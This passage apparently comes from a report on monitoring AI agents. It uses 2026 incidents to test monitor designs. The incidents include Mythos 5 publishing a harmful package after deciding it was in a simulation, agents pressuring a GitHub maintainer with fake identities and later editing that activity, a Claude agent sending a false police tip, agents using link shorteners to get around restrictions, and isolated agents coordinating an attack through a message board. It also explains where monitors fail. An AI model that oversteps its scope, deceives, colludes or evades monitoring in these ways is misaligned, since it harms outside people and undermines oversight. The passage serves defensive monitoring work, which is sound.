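| Offline monitor (actions flagged) | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Incident flagged, but only because of the model's reasoning |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Probably nothing |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had correctly concluded that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack. It then reversed that conclusion, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

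When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The research model's incident suggests that reading an agent's reasoning can also help a monitor. That model eventually wrote that it had broken into a real system, and the monitor flagged the incident because of this admission. It flagged none of the tool calls or their results.

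A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alert if either version flags the session. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would double the computation and add false alarms. If each version wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, together they would wrongly flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they flagged the same ones.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated a similar incident from AISI's own tests. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked results. The researchers warn that invalid justifications in a model's reasoning could make monitoring harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026)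 reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in newer models.

A rule that checks network connections avoids this problem because a connection log contains no reasoning. But the rule can work only if someone has decided which connections to allow.

Auto mode may have blocked the research model so rarely because its instructions tell it not to block the intended work of a security exercise. The effect of a block depends on the model. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a block and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone. The research model rarely continued its attack after a block, but because blocks were so few, the first might have come too late.

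In August, Anthropic deployed a new classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Anthropic, it reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. However, Anthropic built the classifier in response to the first incidents, so they are not an independent test of it.

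#### Stating the scope

None of the four prompts listed the systems in scope. Anthropic tested how much this mattered by replaying parts of the Opus 4.7 run with small changes and measuring how often the model acted against the real company's site.

| Change to the transcript | Acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
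| Notice from the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

An explicit limit made a large difference, but proof that the company was real made almost none, because the model assumed the exercise included the company.

A written scope also gives the monitor something to check the agent's actions against. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to give the monitor the same information. It advises them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). If a setting is wrong, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact is false and may lead the agent to conclude that whatever it can reach is part of the exercise.

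### An exercise with an open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity exercises on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and did not specifically tell them to avoid other uses.

In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, an agent proposed harmful code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

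The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

This anomaly detection worked, but it depended on the agent choosing an unusual route. The monitoring covered AISI's systems in general and was not designed for the exercise. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert. The alert led staff to one harmful run, and they found the others by reviewing all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers.

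A rule against public addresses would have been useless here, and a list of known sites would probably have included GitHub, which hosts many tools such an agent might need. The agent's actions would have been more informative than the sites it visited, because an agent that needs to download tools has no obvious reason to create accounts, message strangers or propose changes to other people's code. If AISI had treated outside sites as read-only, as Chrome's design does for some origins, the first new account could have raised an alert.

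Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) went out of scope, a far higher rate than those considered earlier for the purchasing agent. At that rate, the hypothetical CUSUM monitor with a threshold of 7 would have a precision of about 66%, compared with 2.1% if one session in 1,000 went out of scope. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards and set difficult tasks, so ordinary use should produce far fewer such runs, but the calculation suggests that test environments can justify a more sensitive monitor than everyday work.

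#### Impossible tasks as a warning sign

In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. The mistake does not explain every case, since some agents went out of scope even when they had the information they needed.

Similarly, in Anthropic's January incident, the early Opus 4.6 model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. The trace already contained a clear sign of trouble before the model reached the outside organisation's machine. A monitor could raise an alert whenever an agent tries to stop and cannot, or keeps failing at the only permitted route. For the purchasing agent, a supplier's broken checkout page would be a reason to watch the next visits more closely.

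AISI promised tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and changes to its evaluation design. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had introduced all three and resumed most of its evaluations.

### An agent that could open any page

Anthropic gave the broadest scope to a web agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July the agent reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and used the tip form to say it might have information about a case. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched "the description", but Anthropic noted that the site gave no description of the killer.

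No baseline of sites could have caught this incident. Almost every page was new to the agent, and its assignment included visiting the police site, so only the submission was a problem.

A baseline of actions would have helped only if the agent rarely submitted forms. If it submitted a form other than a search on one visit in 10,000, the tip would score 13.3 on the scale used earlier for visits. But web tasks may often involve filling in forms. If the agent submitted one on one visit in 50, the tip would score only 5.6, less than many ordinary events.

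Comparing the action with the agent's instructions would not have been enough either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, so a monitor that took its rules from them would have had the same gap.

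Two other checks could have worked. The monitor could have considered both the type of action and the type of site, and required approval before the agent submitted anything to a police force, a court or an emergency service. Alternatively, an LLM judge could have compared the text of the form with the page and the task before the agent sent it. The judge could have recognized any eyewitness account as false, because an AI agent cannot have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia.

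#### Discovery and disclosure

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing the television station 6abc, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, where it had gone to spam without reaching an investigator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for the delay.

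Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, before it found the tip. The tip does not necessarily contradict those results, because the search was designed to find much more serious incidents. The new classifier for unexpected internet access would not have been the right tool either, since this agent was supposed to be online.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

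#### Other ways around a limit

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Anthropic groups them into four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
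- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's page-fetching tool

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the four security incidents.

The link-shortening cases show why a monitor has to record redirects and check the final address. It could also treat an agent's use of a link shortener as a signal, because an agent that knows the full address seldom needs a shorter one.

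Fortune reports that Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This suggests that a monitor could check any site for cases where a page refuses a request and the agent then gets the same data by another route. Each visit may look normal on its own, so the monitor would have to keep refusals in the trace and compare them with later visits. Some alerts would be false, because an agent that finds an expired link may properly search for the page's new address.

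### Agents that leave messages for one another

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Jungco reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that the agent behind the breach also accessed four other public services. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

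The agents were not supposed to reach outside systems, so an alert on any public connection would have been appropriate in this case too. The message board is harder to detect. In Anthropic's simplified recreation of the incident, the board is a scratch area on an internal server that distributes software. If the real board was in a similar place, a record of host names would have shown only visits to a server that the agents had good reason to use.

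AISI saw a smaller version of this on GitHub, where one agent left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

Every detector described so far scores one session at a time, and the visit to the board may have been a minor event in each of these sessions. Pooling sessions can even make such visits harder to detect. Suppose 1,200 purchasing sessions each opened the same page on an unfamiliar site once, and the company added those visits to its baseline of 40,000. The site's frequency score would fall from 15.3 to 5.1, and further visits would look routine.

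A monitor can instead look for the connection between sessions. It could store short hashes of the text each session submits and check whether the same text appears on a page another session reads. The company would have to exempt pages where this is normal, such as a supplier's order history, which shows details that earlier sessions entered. The check would miss messages that an agent had reworded or encoded.

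On 23 October, OpenAI described its response in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It has moved training and evaluation of its most advanced models into offline environments and used its strongest models to test the barriers. Those models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, so even an environment meant to be sealed needs an alert for traffic that should be impossible.

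### A catalogue of the incidents that someone noticed

By June 2026, before the incidents above became public, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, defined by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within their task, and the highest is for agents that resisted shutdown or an active investigation. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

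In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it.

That conclusion is reassuring about agents' ability to hide, but the catalogue includes only cases that someone noticed, so 44 out of 44 is not a detection rate. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases. Anthropic's January incident had already happened by then, and nobody knew about it. The catalogue does not give a base rate either. Anthropic's publications supplied 21 of the cases, which may reflect how much the company publishes, and METR chose 18 from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 instances of cheating.

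In the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless after someone publicly challenged its proposed code. The edits changed what outsiders could see but did not alter AISI's logs. An investigator should therefore rely on the monitor's own copy of what the agent submitted, not on what the website shows later.

### The delay between event and detection

| Case | When it happened | When the operator noticed | Delay | What led to the discovery |
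|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Assembling transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic's other three exercises | From April | By 24 July | Up to nearly 4 months | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Anthropic's test logs |
| AISI's exercise | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | An alert about network traffic |

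How easily the scope could be defined had little to do with these delays. Deviations were easiest to define in the January incident, since any public address counted as one, yet that incident took the longest to find. AISI's agents had an open connection, but AISI found the problem within days because a monitor was running at the time.

Waiting for a complaint would not have revealed these incidents. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations affected by its first incidents, and neither had noticed anything. The Philadelphia police had not noticed anything either. The purchasing company should not assume that a supplier would report a strange order or an odd message in a quotation form.

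When detection takes longer, companies also have to keep their records longer. Anthropic could investigate the January incident only because the transcript still existed in August. If the purchasing company deleted its traces after 90 days, it could not reconstruct a session from eight months earlier. Over the 72 days that the false tip went unnoticed, the purchasing company's agent would have run 72,000 more sessions, any of which might have repeated the same mistake.

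Runs in Anthropic's four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that read each transcript only when the run ended could have been more than a day late. Even an hour's delay can be too long. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the registry's own security system removed it, and by then 15 systems had run it.
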